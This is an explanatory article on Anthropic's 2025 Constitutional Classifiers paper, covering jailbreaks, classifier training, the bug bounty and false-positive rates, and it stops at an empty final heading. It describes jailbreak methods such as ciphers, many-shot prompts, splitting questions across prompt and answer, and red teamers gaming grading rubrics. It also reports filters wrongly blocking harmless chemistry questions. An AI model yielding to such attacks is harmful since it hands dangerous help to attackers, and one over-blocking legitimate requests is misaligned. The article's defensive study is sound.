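# Constitutional Classifiers: Anthropic's January 2025 paper on defending language models against universal jailbreaks

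## The problem: jailbreaks that work on almost every question

Constitutional Classifiers are filters for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. One filter checks what a user sends to the model, and another checks what the model writes back. Either can stop the exchange if it detects, for example, instructions for making a chemical weapon. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which they posted on 31 January 2025 and Anthropic announced on 3 February. The paper carries the name of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, which Anthropic introduced publicly only after the release. The team, then led by the paper's first author, Mrinank Sharma, worked on resistance to jailbreaks, automated attacks to test models, and ways of monitoring models for misuse and misalignment.

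### Why refusal training was not enough

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give harmful answers that its developers trained it to refuse. In its announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic mentions two simple methods: flooding the model with very long prompts, and changing the style of the input in odd ways, such as using random capital letters. Other jailbreaks ask the model to play a character who has no rules. Anthropic also says that researchers described similar attacks more than ten years earlier, and that it still knew of no fully robust deep-learning model in production.

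Developers usually start with red teaming, in which authorized testers attack the model. They then train the model to refuse the attacks that worked. Sharma and colleagues point out that Anthropic did this with Claude and Meta with Llama 3, but that the approach still leaves models open to whole families of attacks. Many-shot jailbreaking, for example, fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant that complies, and GCG uses an algorithm to search for a string of characters that gets the model to answer. In the team's own early experiments, training on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code.

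The paper also provides weaker evidence for the same point. The team ran a random tenth of the prompts from its red-teaming programme on a helpful-only model, which is trained to be helpful but not to refuse. About 16% of the prompts drew an answer with at least half the detail such a model gives when asked the plain question. With refusal training, the figure was still about 14%. The team thinks the starting figure is low because the red teamers reworded their questions so heavily to get past the filters that they often ended up asking something else. A refusal-trained model also has little reason to refuse a disguised question. The comparison therefore shows that refusal training adds little protection against people who disguise their requests, but it doesn't measure how the model treats open ones.

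### The case for stopping universal jailbreaks

Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks, which they define as prompting approaches, possibly automated, that reliably get past a model's safeguards "on the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and draw out specific, highly detailed harmful information. Other jailbreaks may work on one question and fail on the next. Anyone with a universal jailbreak has, in effect, a copy of the model without safeguards.

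Constitutional Classifiers focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The concern is uplift, the added ability that a model gives a person to do something harmful, especially a person with no expertise. Such a person has to get through a long technical process and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so the model's answers have to be reliable. The model has to help with nearly all of the questions that come up along the way, since one unexplained step can stall the whole attempt. Its help also has to be correct in the details, because general textbook knowledge isn't enough to carry out a laboratory procedure. A universal jailbreak provides all of this, while a jailbreak that works on only two questions out of ten or yields only a vague outline does not.

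The argument is strongest for novices. A trained chemist who lacks a single step needs only one good answer, and a narrow jailbreak might provide it. An attacker could also collect several narrow jailbreaks and use a different one for each question. "Constitutional Classifiers" acknowledges this, and its scoring of red teamers also pools all the attempts that each person made. It says that preventing universal jailbreaks would significantly cut real-world CBRN risk "once these risks become substantial", which leaves open how large the risk from the models of early 2025 was.

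### A rough model of uplift

Sharma and colleagues quantify the argument with a simple example. Suppose a harmful process has N steps and fails unless every step succeeds. Suppose also that a person completes a step 95% of the time with an answer as detailed as a helpful-only model would give, 50% of the time with half that detail, and 5% of the time with less than half.

Someone who uses a helpful-only model gets the full detail every time, so the chance of finishing is 0.95 multiplied by itself N times. For a model behind the filters, the authors assume full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the other 40%, figures that they base on the best red teamer in their programme. The average chance per step is then

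0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

and the chance of finishing is 0.77 multiplied by itself N times. The gap per step looks modest, but it compounds:

| Steps | Chance of finishing, helpful-only model | Chance of finishing, guarded model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 8 |
| 25 | 28% | 0.15% | 190 |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000 |

*Constitutional Classifiers* reports a median reduction of about 100,000-fold for the 50-step case. The table's figure of 36,000 differs because it uses the average chance of success instead of the median. A few lucky attempts with unusually few half-detail steps raise that average. In the median attempt, 20 of the 50 steps get only half the detail. Each of those steps divides the chance of success by 1.9 (0.95 over 0.50), and 1.9 multiplied by itself 20 times is about 380,000. Both 36,000 and 380,000 are within a factor of four of the published figure,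 which is as close as we can expect from such a coarse model.

The ratio of 36,000 assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that a failed step ends the attempt. *Constitutional Classifiers* concedes that a real person could often recover from a mistake by asking again. The paper does not include a variant with retries, but if the person notices each failure and tries the step once more at the same odds, the chances per step rise to 99.75% with full detail and 75% with half. Over 50 steps, the helpful-only model then leads to success 88% of the time and the guarded model about 0.5% of the time. The gap is still large, but the ratio falls to roughly 190.

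Some of the errors run the other way. The 60/40 split reflects the best performer out of more than a hundred participants, who also received feedback on which answers had scored well, and the authors think it overstates what an ordinary attacker could do. They call the model illustrative rather than a precise estimate, and they warn that their error bars leave out any error in the model itself. It is believable that partial answers hurt an attacker more as the process gets longer, but the figure of five orders of magnitude reflects the model's assumptions as much as the filters' performance.

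### What a defence had to do

Sharma and colleagues set themselves three requirements, the first of which is robustness to universal jailbreaks. That requirement alone would be too easy to meet, because a filter that blocked every message would stop every jailbreak.

The defence also has to be practical to deploy. The filters need computing power on top of what the chat model uses, and both this inference overhead and any delay must stay reasonable. Chat products stream answers, showing each token (a word or a piece of a word) as the model writes it. The filters must preserve this streaming without delaying the first token. They must also keep false positives, harmless questions or answers that they wrongly block, rare, because too many drive away legitimate users.

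The last requirement is flexibility. Developers will worry about new kinds of harm, and attackers will invent new methods, so the team wanted a defence it could update without starting again.

These requirements partly explain why Anthropic chose separate filters over other defences. A developer could remove dangerous material from the data before training the model, but that is hard to adjust afterwards. Methods that try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject often fail to erase it fully. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers can make it more robust, but this adds delay and may take a lot of computing. Some researchers work on the model's internal activity instead, but the more advanced versions of this require changes to how the developer trains the chat model, whereas filters leave that model unchanged. The team argued these points without testing the rival defences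 side by side with its classifiers. Its experiments compared the classifiers with an unfiltered model and with general-purpose models instructed to act as filters.

### Why Anthropic needed it in early 2025

In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 15 October 2024, Anthropic also promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into levels, and all of Anthropic's models at the time fell under the baseline, ASL-2, which already included refusal training and a bounty for reporting universal jailbreaks.

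A stricter level, ASL-3, would apply once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. This help would be measured against what such people could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. To release a model beyond that threshold, Anthropic would have to show by red teaming, among other things, that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophe. Consistently eliciting such information is close to the definition of a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic could not meet the standard, even with interim measures, it would have to withhold the model.

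Anthropic did not specify how many hours of red teaming would suffice or what would count as a pass, so the paper's tests also served as a first attempt at such a demonstration. Anthropic had already described the filters in a non-binding plan for its ASL-3 safeguards, published the day the policy took effect. The plan had four layers: controls on who gets access, real-time classifiers on prompts and answers, slower monitoring after the fact, and rapid repair when someone finds a jailbreak. It also specified that the classifiers on answers should update their score as the tokens arrive. The paper develops the real-time classifier layer. In its February announcement, Anthropic said it hoped this layer would let it manage jailbreak risk for models past the CBRN threshold, and it recommended using other defences alongside. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, releasing version 3.0 in February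 2026, so these details apply to the time of the paper.

### What "constitution" means here

The "constitution" in Constitutional Classifiers is a list, in ordinary language, of categories of permitted and restricted content. Anthropic has also used the word for other things. Anthropic gives the example that recipes for mustard are permitted but recipes for mustard gas are not. A language model uses the list to write training examples for the filters. The chat model that the filters protect, called the "guarded model" in the paper, does not learn from the list.

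The older use comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained a chat model to be harmless with only about ten principles of conduct. The model wrote an answer, criticised it against one of the principles and revised it, and the team trained a model on the revisions. Then a model judged pairs of answers by the same principles, and the team used its preferences in a further round of training. Both methods use an AI system to turn a short text written by people into a large amount of training data that would otherwise have required human labels. But Bai and colleagues changed how the chat model itself behaves, whereas the classifiers are separate from it and can block an answer that it would otherwise have given.

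*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published a year after the classifiers paper, describes the values and character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic says that its previous constitution was a list of standalone principles, and that it now explains its reasons because it wants the model to use judgment in situations that no rule foresaw. The document also contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on significant help with a biological-weapons attack, so it overlaps in subject with the filters. Claude can be relied on to follow those prohibitions only if its training has worked, and the filters are there for when it hasn't.

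Sharma and colleagues used different constitutions for the two main systems in their paper. The prototype system, whose constitution covered CBRN weapons, guarded the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against human attackers in a bug bounty. It proved robust but refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. The improved system, whose constitution covered chemical weapons, needed less compute and guarded the October 2024 version of the same model in automated tests. The paper's two headline figures, a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals and an inference overhead of 23.7%, apply only to the improved system.

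## How the classifiers are trained and how they block an answer

The prototype and the improved system use the same basic training method. The team writes a constitution, uses a language model to turn it into a large set of labelled examples, and varies the wording of those examples. It then fine-tunes two language models on the result, which means training existing models further on a narrower task. Sharma and colleagues had first tried the simpler approach of giving a general-purpose model written instructions for judging messages, and had asked outside red teamers to attack it. They moved to fine-tuning because they could repair a weakness by adding training examples, and because a model specialised for one task needs less computing power. The paper leaves out some details of the process to keep the system secure.

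### The constitution

The paper includes the improved system's chemical-weapons constitution. Its short restricted part covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's most tightly controlled group. It also covers ways around the controls on Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals.

The permitted part is much longer. It includes ordinary chemistry, such as household products, common medications and high-school experiments, and everyday non-chemistry requests, such as gardening advice. It also includes harmful activities unrelated to chemical weapons, such as phishing and forging identity papers. The label "harmless" means only that this filter should let them through, so Claude's own refusal training has to deal with them.

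Some of the permitted categories, such as purifying natural gas and scaling up agricultural production, share vocabulary with the restricted ones. A classifier that reacted only to words like "purification" would misclassify these, so the examples presumably train it to classify requests by their subject rather than by single words.

It is unclear how much of this the prototype had. Sharma and colleagues say in the main text that they greatly expanded the harmless constitution for the improved system, but in an appendix they describe explicitly including one as a change from the prototype. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the constitution had three parts by May 2025, when the company began using the method in production with its model Claude Opus 4: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be permissible but are also relevant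 to the threat. The third part covers the cases that a filter is most likely to get wrong.

### From rules to training examples

A helpful-only model writes queries for every category in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. An ordinary chat model would refuse much of this work. Even a helpful-only model sometimes goes off topic or refuses, so the team uses another model to find and remove the refusals. Otherwise, a refusal to answer a dangerous question could end up in the training data as an example of a harmful answer.

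The team then augments the examples, changing their form but keeping their meaning. It translates them into other languages, paraphrases them, changes the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also combines these changes, so one query can yield many training examples with the same label.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used an early version of the training set in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. It covered biological weapons and had about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Models from the Claude 3.5 series wrote all of the prompts.

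If augmentation is applied mostly to harmful examples, a classifier may learn to treat a foreign language as a sign of danger. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an openly released input classifier from Astroware AI, identifies this risk. The classifier's developers adopted Anthropic's constitution method and distributed 46 languages evenly across harmful and harmless prompts.

Synthetic text also differs from what people type, so the team added pools of benign queries and answers collected from outside contractors rather than from Claude's users. For the prototype, the pool consisted of preference-modelling datasets, which developers use to teach a chat model which of two answers people prefer.

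### Automated red teaming

For the prototype, the team also generated data by giving a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and having it write new attacks. The model first outlined a whole conversation in stages and then filled in each stage, which produced longer and more complex attacks than a single request would. The team added the attacks that worked to a pool and drew examples from it to prompt the next round.

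At first, the team counted an attack as successful if it drew an answer that was harmful and not a refusal, but many such answers had little to do with the original question. Training on all these attacks made the classifiers block too many harmless prompts, and training on loosely relevant ones lowered the classifiers' scores in the team's automated tests. The team then kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer to the same question asked plainly. It added a nearly equal number of innocent questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Attacks and innocent questions together generally made up less than 2% of the training examples.

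Sharma and colleagues found that this data helped the prototype, but they left it out of the improved system. In preliminary experiments, the innocent questions came too close to the restricted categories and blurred the distinction the classifier was supposed to learn. The researchers give no figures for either finding and say they did not test all of their practical advice in controlled experiments. In May 2025, however, Anthropic listed automated red teaming among the improvements it had begun to make to its production classifiers.

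### The input classifier

The team trained the input classifier to predict the next token. Each conversation goes into a fixed template, after a description of what counts as harmful and before an unfinished sentence about whether the conversation was harmful. The classifier's score is the probability it assigns to "harmful" as the next word, rather than "not".

The template includes the whole dialogue so far, with the system prompt and any earlier answers. The classifier should flag information useful for causing widespread harm with chemical weapons. It should also flag text that makes no sense and any attempt to teach the model a cipher, a new language or some other code, whatever the coded message contains. The rule on codes is there because the output classifier cannot judge an answer written in a code that is explained only in the user's prompt. The rule also applies to people who use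 ciphers for fun.

### The output classifier

Chat products stream their answers, so a filter that waits for the full answer must either hold the text back or let the user read harmful material before it is checked. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) call waiting for the full answer full detection, and judging the answer as it is generated partial detection. They note that several existing tools do partial detection with classifiers trained only on finished answers, which tend to react late because they work better with more text.

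Sharma and colleagues avoided this mismatch by training the output classifier on unfinished answers. They added a value head, which is a small linear layer, to a language model. The value head turns the model's internal state at each token into one number, and a sigmoid function converts that number to a score between 0 and 1. The score estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the part written so far. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The classifier can store its earlier computations, so it does not have to process the whole answer again for each new token.

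Each training answer has T tokens and one label y, which is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Training minimises this loss:

Loss = λ × (next-token loss) + sum over t = 1 to T of BCE(y, p(t))

Here p(t) is the predicted probability of harm after t tokens. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln p(t) for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p(t)) for a harmless one, so a mistake made with high confidence adds far more to the loss than one made with low confidence. The next-token term, weighted by λ, trains the classifier on ordinary text prediction as well. It acts as a regulariser, which discourages overfitting to the training examples.

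There are two natural choices for p(t). One is the direct score s(t), the value head's output at that token. The other is the cumulative maximum, the highest score so far. Suppose that the threshold is 0.6 and that an answer gets these scores:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Cumulative maximum | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

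The system stops the answer at the fourth token and cannot reverse that decision, so the fifth score would make no difference even if it were 0.01. The cumulative maximum accounts for this in training. If the answer were harmless and every score after the fourth token were 0.05, each later token would add about 0.05 to the loss with direct scores but about 1.24 with the cumulative maximum, because the false alarm at the fourth token counts again at every later position. The classifier therefore learns to raise its score only when it has good evidence.

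The drawback is that only the highest-scoring token gets any correction. In the table, training on the fifth position would adjust the score of the fourth token and leave the fifth alone. Early in training, when the scores mean little, this can make learning unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore blended the two:

p(t) = (1 − ω) × s(t) + ω × max(s(1), …, s(t))

The weight ω rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. When ω is 0.5, for example, the fifth token in the table has a p of 0.675.

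The training loss for Constitutional Classifiers has a term for every unfinished stretch of the answer, so they can judge an answer as it is written. This contradicts Li and colleagues, who write that the classifiers typically take complete answers and do not natively support streaming. The two methods differ mainly in their labels. Li and colleagues labelled the individual words of about 29,000 answers, using a language model to find harmful sentences and then marking the nouns, verbs and other content words in them. Their monitor reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed harm and false alarms) above 0.95 after an average of 18% of an answer's tokens. They tested it on general harmful content, so the result can't be compared directly with Anthropic's.

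Sharma and colleagues needed only one label per answer, which takes much less labelling, but a single label doesn't show where the harm begins. Two answers may open with the same innocent paragraph, then one gives harmful instructions and the other a safety lecture. If such pairs are equally common, a classifier trained to predict the label directly at each token does best by scoring the shared paragraph 0.5, even though nothing in it is harmful. The cumulative maximum counteracts this by heavily penalising high early scores in harmless answers, but it may not be the best remedy. In the follow-up paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared several losses and found that averaging the scores over neighbouring tokens and giving more weight to tokens with high scores beat both the cumulative maximum and the gradual blend. They ran that comparison on linear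 probes, very small classifiers that use the chat model's internal activity, so the 2025 classifiers might not have gained as much.

### What the design experiments found

Sharma and colleagues tested several of their choices by changing one thing and retraining. The largest reported effect came from the harmless constitution. Including the examples generated from it improved robustness by over 40% compared with using only the fixed benign pool. Harmless examples help catch attacks because a classifier that recognizes harmless content better can use a lower threshold. If a classifier gives chemistry homework scores as high as 0.8, for example, the team has to set the threshold above 0.8 to avoid blocking homework, and an attack that scores 0.7 gets through.

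The team also removed the three groups of permitted categories one at a time. Each removal worsened performance, especially for the output classifier, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers. Preliminary experiments suggested that the list of permitted categories could usefully keep growing. When the team added subjects that a classifier had wrongly blocked and retrained it, false positives fell.

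*HaloGuard 1.0* takes this lesson further. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories, and for every harmful one its developers generated a benign counterpart with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different intent. Across seven public benchmarks, its smaller model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. HaloGuard covers many kinds of harm but checks only prompts, so it has no equivalent of the output classifier.

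The team also compared three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku as starting points for the classifiers: a base model that had only learned to predict text, a model trained as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and one with further helpful-only training. The base model gave the best input and output classifiers, so the improved system started from it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a chat model has already been trained to judge what is harmful, and that this interferes with learning the constitution's rules. For instance, it might treat any talk of explosives as dangerous when the constitution restricts only chemical weapons.

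Next-token prediction also outperformed the value head for both classifiers, by a wider margin for the input classifier. The authors give three possible reasons: next-token prediction resembles the model's original training, it adds no new parameters that might overfit, and the template explains the task. They still used the somewhat weaker value head for the output classifier because it made streaming simpler to implement, and streaming lets answers appear without a wait.

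Larger classifiers caught more attacks at a fixed false-positive rate in a comparison of five model sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet series, all trained with the same data and settings. Haiku classifiers also improved with more training data and, generally, with more kinds of data augmentation. Adding examples to the instructions of a general-purpose Claude 3.5 Sonnet made it a better filter, but it still performed worse than the smaller fine-tuned classifiers.

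Surprisingly, the output classifier did better on attack styles held out of training than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues explain that the held-out prompts were new to the input classifier, but the answers they produced were not necessarily unusual. More unusual attacks also tended to make the guarded model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious.

### Setting the thresholds

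A score blocks nothing until someone chooses a threshold, and the system needs one for each classifier. For the improved system, the team tried many pairs and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while the whole system stayed within three limits on false positives:

- on conversations of several turns from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, an increase of at most 0.5% over the unguarded model;
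- on single-turn WildChat queries, a rate of at most 5%;
- on OR-Bench, a benchmark for wrongful refusals with many borderline prompts, an increase of at most 5%.

Because the limits apply to the whole system, the two classifiers share one allowance for mistakes. A stricter input threshold leaves less of it for the output classifier.

The team chose the two thresholds using its own jailbreak dataset, which it also used to evaluate the system. This could make the results look better than they would on new attacks, but the effect is probably small because the team tuned only two numbers.

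The team prioritized robustness in the prototype and accepted far more refusals. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that the production classifiers, by contrast, were smaller than those in the company's earlier public challenge and had a lower target for false positives, which might make them less robust.

### Does the system stop an answer soon enough?

An output classifier can correctly flag a harmful answer but do so too late, after the user has read the important part. Sharma and colleagues checked for this with 10,000 full answers to jailbreak attempts against the improved system, which blocked 96.70% of the attempts. Where only the output classifier had flagged the answer, they cut it off at the first token whose score passed the threshold, leaving the text a user would have seen. A language model then compared that text with a helpful-only model's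 answer to the same question. It judged 117 of the shortened answers harmful, which means the system stopped the answer too late in 1.17% of all attempts.

These 117 cases are in addition to the 330 attempts that the system did not block at all. The output classifier's own rate of late stops must be higher than 1.17%, because the 10,000 attempts include some that the input classifier had already caught. The paper does not report how many answers the output classifier stopped by itself, so the exact rate is unknown. A language model judged each fragment, and the paper reports no check by human experts.

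The check also depends on the surrounding software stopping an answer as soon as the classifier flags it. During the bug bounty on the prototype, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team traced it to this error.

### Each classifier judges one side

The input classifier receives the conversation up to and including the user's latest message. The output classifier receives only the model's answer, so neither classifier can compare a new request with the reply to it.

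This leaves a gap for attacks that spread the harm across the prompt and the answer. A prompt can split a forbidden question into innocent-looking pieces for the model to put together. An answer can use innocent names for dangerous substances, so that it makes sense only to someone who has read the prompt. Training the input classifier to block codes was meant to close this gap, but it works only when the classifier detects that the user is setting one up. Anthropic later acknowledged in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that part of the system's weakness came from evaluating inputs and outputs separately, and replaced the pair with a classifier that considers both together.

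Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, had already built a classifier that assessed the prompt and the answer together, to stop models from helping users build bombs. Sharma and two others who wrote the 2025 paper also took part in that work. The classifier did better than the other defences they tested, although one existing jailbreak still defeated it. It assessed an answer only after the model had finished it, and it wrote out its reasoning before classifying the answer, so it would not suit a chat product that streams its text.

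Saving compute may have been another reason not to give the output classifier the input, although Sharma and colleagues don't say so. In their sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude's website, the average input was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600. An output classifier that also read the input would have had to process more than 30 times as much text.

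## What the paper's tests and cost measurements showed

Sharma and colleagues had people attack the prototype over two months, but tested the improved system on a fixed set of about 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The evidence that the filters withstand determined attackers therefore comes from a version too restrictive for everyday use. The evidence that they are affordable comes from the improved system, which no red teamers attacked for the paper.

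### The bug bounty on the prototype

Anthropic ran the bounty through HackerOne, which organises such programmes. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic chose 405 to invite, mostly by having Claude 3 Opus score the applications for effort, skill and ethics. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of those invited as active, meaning that each sent at least 15 queries and was blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

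Each participant received ten CBRN questions that the team considered safe to hand out. Participants had to find one jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behind the prototype classifiers, to answer all ten. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total. Participants knew how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could also revise a report once after learning which of their answers had passed, help that a real attacker would not have.

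The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract is the low end of an estimate. The team divided its usage logs into equal time slots and counted a slot as time worked if a person sent a query in it. It chose the slot length by fitting the totals to the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. This gave a mean of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The authors warn that respondents may have overstated their hours. The mean is equivalent to about 26 hours per active participant.

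### Grading the answers

To measure how much harmful detail an answer contained, the team built a rubric for each question. They took five answers from a helpful-only model, had a language model list each answer's key points by topic, and merged the five lists. A new answer scored a point for each topic it covered.

Even a helpful-only answer usually covers only about two-thirds of the topics in the merged rubric, so the team compared answers with the average helpful-only score. An answer passed, and counted towards a payout, if it scored at least half of that average. An answer could therefore meet this "half-detail" threshold with fewer than half of the rubric's topics. For one question about a toxin, it needed only five of 12. When the team analysed the results, it also applied a stricter threshold, which required an answer to match the average helpful-only score.

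### What the red teamers achieved

Participants filed 113 reports. The team excluded 28, mostly because they were invalid or concerned the wrong subject, and analysed the other 85. No report contained answers to all ten questions at half detail, although nine contained answers to more than six. The best report contained five answers at full detail. Because people can combine several jailbreaks, the team also pooled each participant's reports. The best participant then had six answers at full detail.

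Whether this amounts to "no universal jailbreak" depends on how strictly "universal" is defined. The paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on the vast majority of queries, but the bounty counted only those that succeeded on all ten questions. Nine reports contained answers to at least seven questions at half detail, and a less demanding judge might call the best of those universal. At full detail the claim is much better supported, since no report had answers to more than half of the questions.

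The full-detail result also has a weakness. Participants earned their money once an answer had half the detail, and they never saw their exact scores, so they had little reason to add more. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people might have found stronger attacks with better incentives.

Combining reports also matters more when the threshold is half detail. The 60/40 split in the paper's uplift model comes from the top red teamer's results. If the split describes that person's actual record, they obtained all ten answers at half detail or better by combining reports. This would give an attacker much of the benefit of a universal jailbreak, though it would not count as one because it took more than one strategy.

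The choice of questions also affected the outcome. At half detail, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest. Passing a test that requires all ten answers therefore depends largely on the hardest few questions. The authors recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

These results exclude the report that appeared to succeed because of the software error in stopping flagged answers. Excluding it is reasonable when judging the classifiers, but an attacker on a live product would also have benefited from the error, so the whole system was weaker than its classifiers.

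### Did the best reports beat the filters or the grading?

Sharma and colleagues argue that the most successful participants mainly exploited the rubrics. Some reworded harmful questions into innocent ones on related subjects. Others asked for very long answers, which earned points by including a lot of material. On the toxin question, one report reached the pass mark of five by combining the answers to four prompts about general laboratory methods. Another scored eight with answers about a harmless product instead. Neither mentioned the toxin, and the authors judged both less useful to an attacker than an answer from a helpful-only model.

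None of the successful attacks used well-known universal jailbreaks that state their harmful purpose openly, such as many-shot jailbreaking. This supports the team's interpretation. So does the lack of a grading safeguard during the bounty: the team later added a language model to check whether each answer addressed the original question. Still, the judgement that high-scoring answers were not very dangerous rests on the team's own review, which the paper illustrates with two submissions on a single question. The team also accepts that the rubrics could miss harmful answers.

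If they are right about the grading, the pass counts overstate how often the filters failed. Participants would also have spent part of those thousands of hours learning to satisfy a grader, so the classifiers themselves may have faced a less intense attack than the total suggests.

### What each part of the defence added

To measure each component's effect, the team also tested the classifiers on the sample of red-teaming prompts that succeeded 16% of the time on the helpful-only model and 14% with refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

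The red teamers' heavy rewording probably explains why even the unguarded rate is so low, since the model answered the reworded question but was graded on a rubric written for the original. Most of these prompts could not have succeeded on any system, so the useful comparison is between the versions. The input classifier stopped about six in seven of the attacks that worked against refusal training alone, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest.

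The 0.5% success rate is per prompt, and attackers can send as many prompts as they like. Someone who sent 200 typical prompts would expect one to succeed. The rate is therefore weak evidence about universal jailbreaks, and the bounty's report-by-report results are better evidence.

The team also applied its improved training method to the prototype's CBRN domain and ran the same prompts against the resulting classifiers. Fewer succeeded than against the prototype, but the comparison favours the newer classifiers because the red teamers had designed their attacks around the prototype.

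### Automated tests of the improved system

To test the improved system, the team wrote ten questions about chemical weapons and disguised them in thousands of ways by combining elements of published jailbreaks, attacks its own staff had found, and changes to the text such as ciphers, translation and rewording. It designed some of the prompts specifically to get past classifiers. The team discarded every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

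These prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its refusal training, compared with 14% for the sample from the bounty's red teamers. The rate was higher because the team had already removed the attacks that had lost their meaning. With the improved classifiers added, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

The grading also differed from the bounty's. An answer did not need as much harmful detail to count against the system, only a quarter of the average helpful-only score with a minimum of two topics. Before scoring, a language model translated any coded answer into plain English. Another check then confirmed that the answer addressed the original question, which made it harder to score points with irrelevant text.

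Anthropic's announcement links the 4.4% success rate to the full set of 10,000 prompts, but Sharma and colleagues describe it as coming from held-out attempts. Their held-out set contains 5,681 prompts built from techniques that the team had not used to augment the training data. The held-out set is the more likely source, because the system failed to block only 330 of the 10,000 prompts, and a 4.4% success rate would need 440. Adding the 117 late stops would bring the total to 447, but the main evaluation judged whole answers and did not count late stops.

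The distinction matters because blocking unfamiliar techniques is better evidence than blocking familiar ones. If the held-out reading is right, about 250 prompts got through. The team also found that no single transformation produced answers to all ten questions, so none of the techniques in the set was a universal jailbreak. But the prompts were fixed, so the test didn't measure what happens when an attacker finds a disguise that works on seven questions and adjusts it for the other three.

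The paper also compares the classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet used as a filter and guided only by written instructions. The team tried three versions: plain instructions, instructions to reason before deciding, and instructions with 32 worked examples. The trained classifiers caught more attacks than any of these versions, caused fewer extra refusals, and cost less to run.

### How often the filters blocked harmless requests

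The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website, which ruled it out as a product. The improved system did far better, but its cost to users depends heavily on what they ask about:

| System | Test material | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, CBRN | Claude.ai traffic | about 44% of all traffic refused |
| Improved method, prototype's CBRN domain | Claude.ai traffic | about 1.74% |
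| Improved system, chemical weapons | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Improved system, chemical weapons | 1,000 chats about chemistry | 3.4 points more than without classifiers |
| Improved system, chemical weapons | MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| Improved system, chemical weapons | GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

The rise of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 conversations out of 5,000. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant, but the classifiers may still have caused extra refusals, because the team measured both systems on the same sample and a filter can only add refusals. It is uncertain how well 19 cases represent the traffic as a whole. Treated as a simple count, they are compatible with a true rate of roughly 0.2% to 0.6%.

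The figure also covers only chemical weapons. The 1.74% figure, which is more than four times as high, is more relevant to a developer who wants to guard against all CBRN weapons. The two measurements are not quite comparable, since one is a false-positive rate and the other is an increase over the unguarded model, but a filter that covers more subjects has more chances to make mistakes.

The classifiers increased refusals most noticeably on chemistry questions. The team used a language model to pick out 1,000 conversations about chemistry from WildChat. Claude refused 3.6% of them by itself, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase for general traffic. The 3.4% figure may be slightly too low, because the team had also used WildChat to set the classifiers' thresholds.

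The two exam benchmarks suggest that wrongful blocking mostly affects people with advanced technical questions. The classifiers wrongly blocked only 1.50% of chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but more than a quarter of those in GPQA, which is written at graduate level. Few people send a chatbot exam questions that difficult, but a working chemist's questions probably resemble GPQA more than they resemble average traffic. Sharma and colleagues attribute the problem to the classifiers' limited understanding of technical material. Consistent with this, they found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, though larger classifiers also cost more to run.

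### Where the 23.7% overhead comes from

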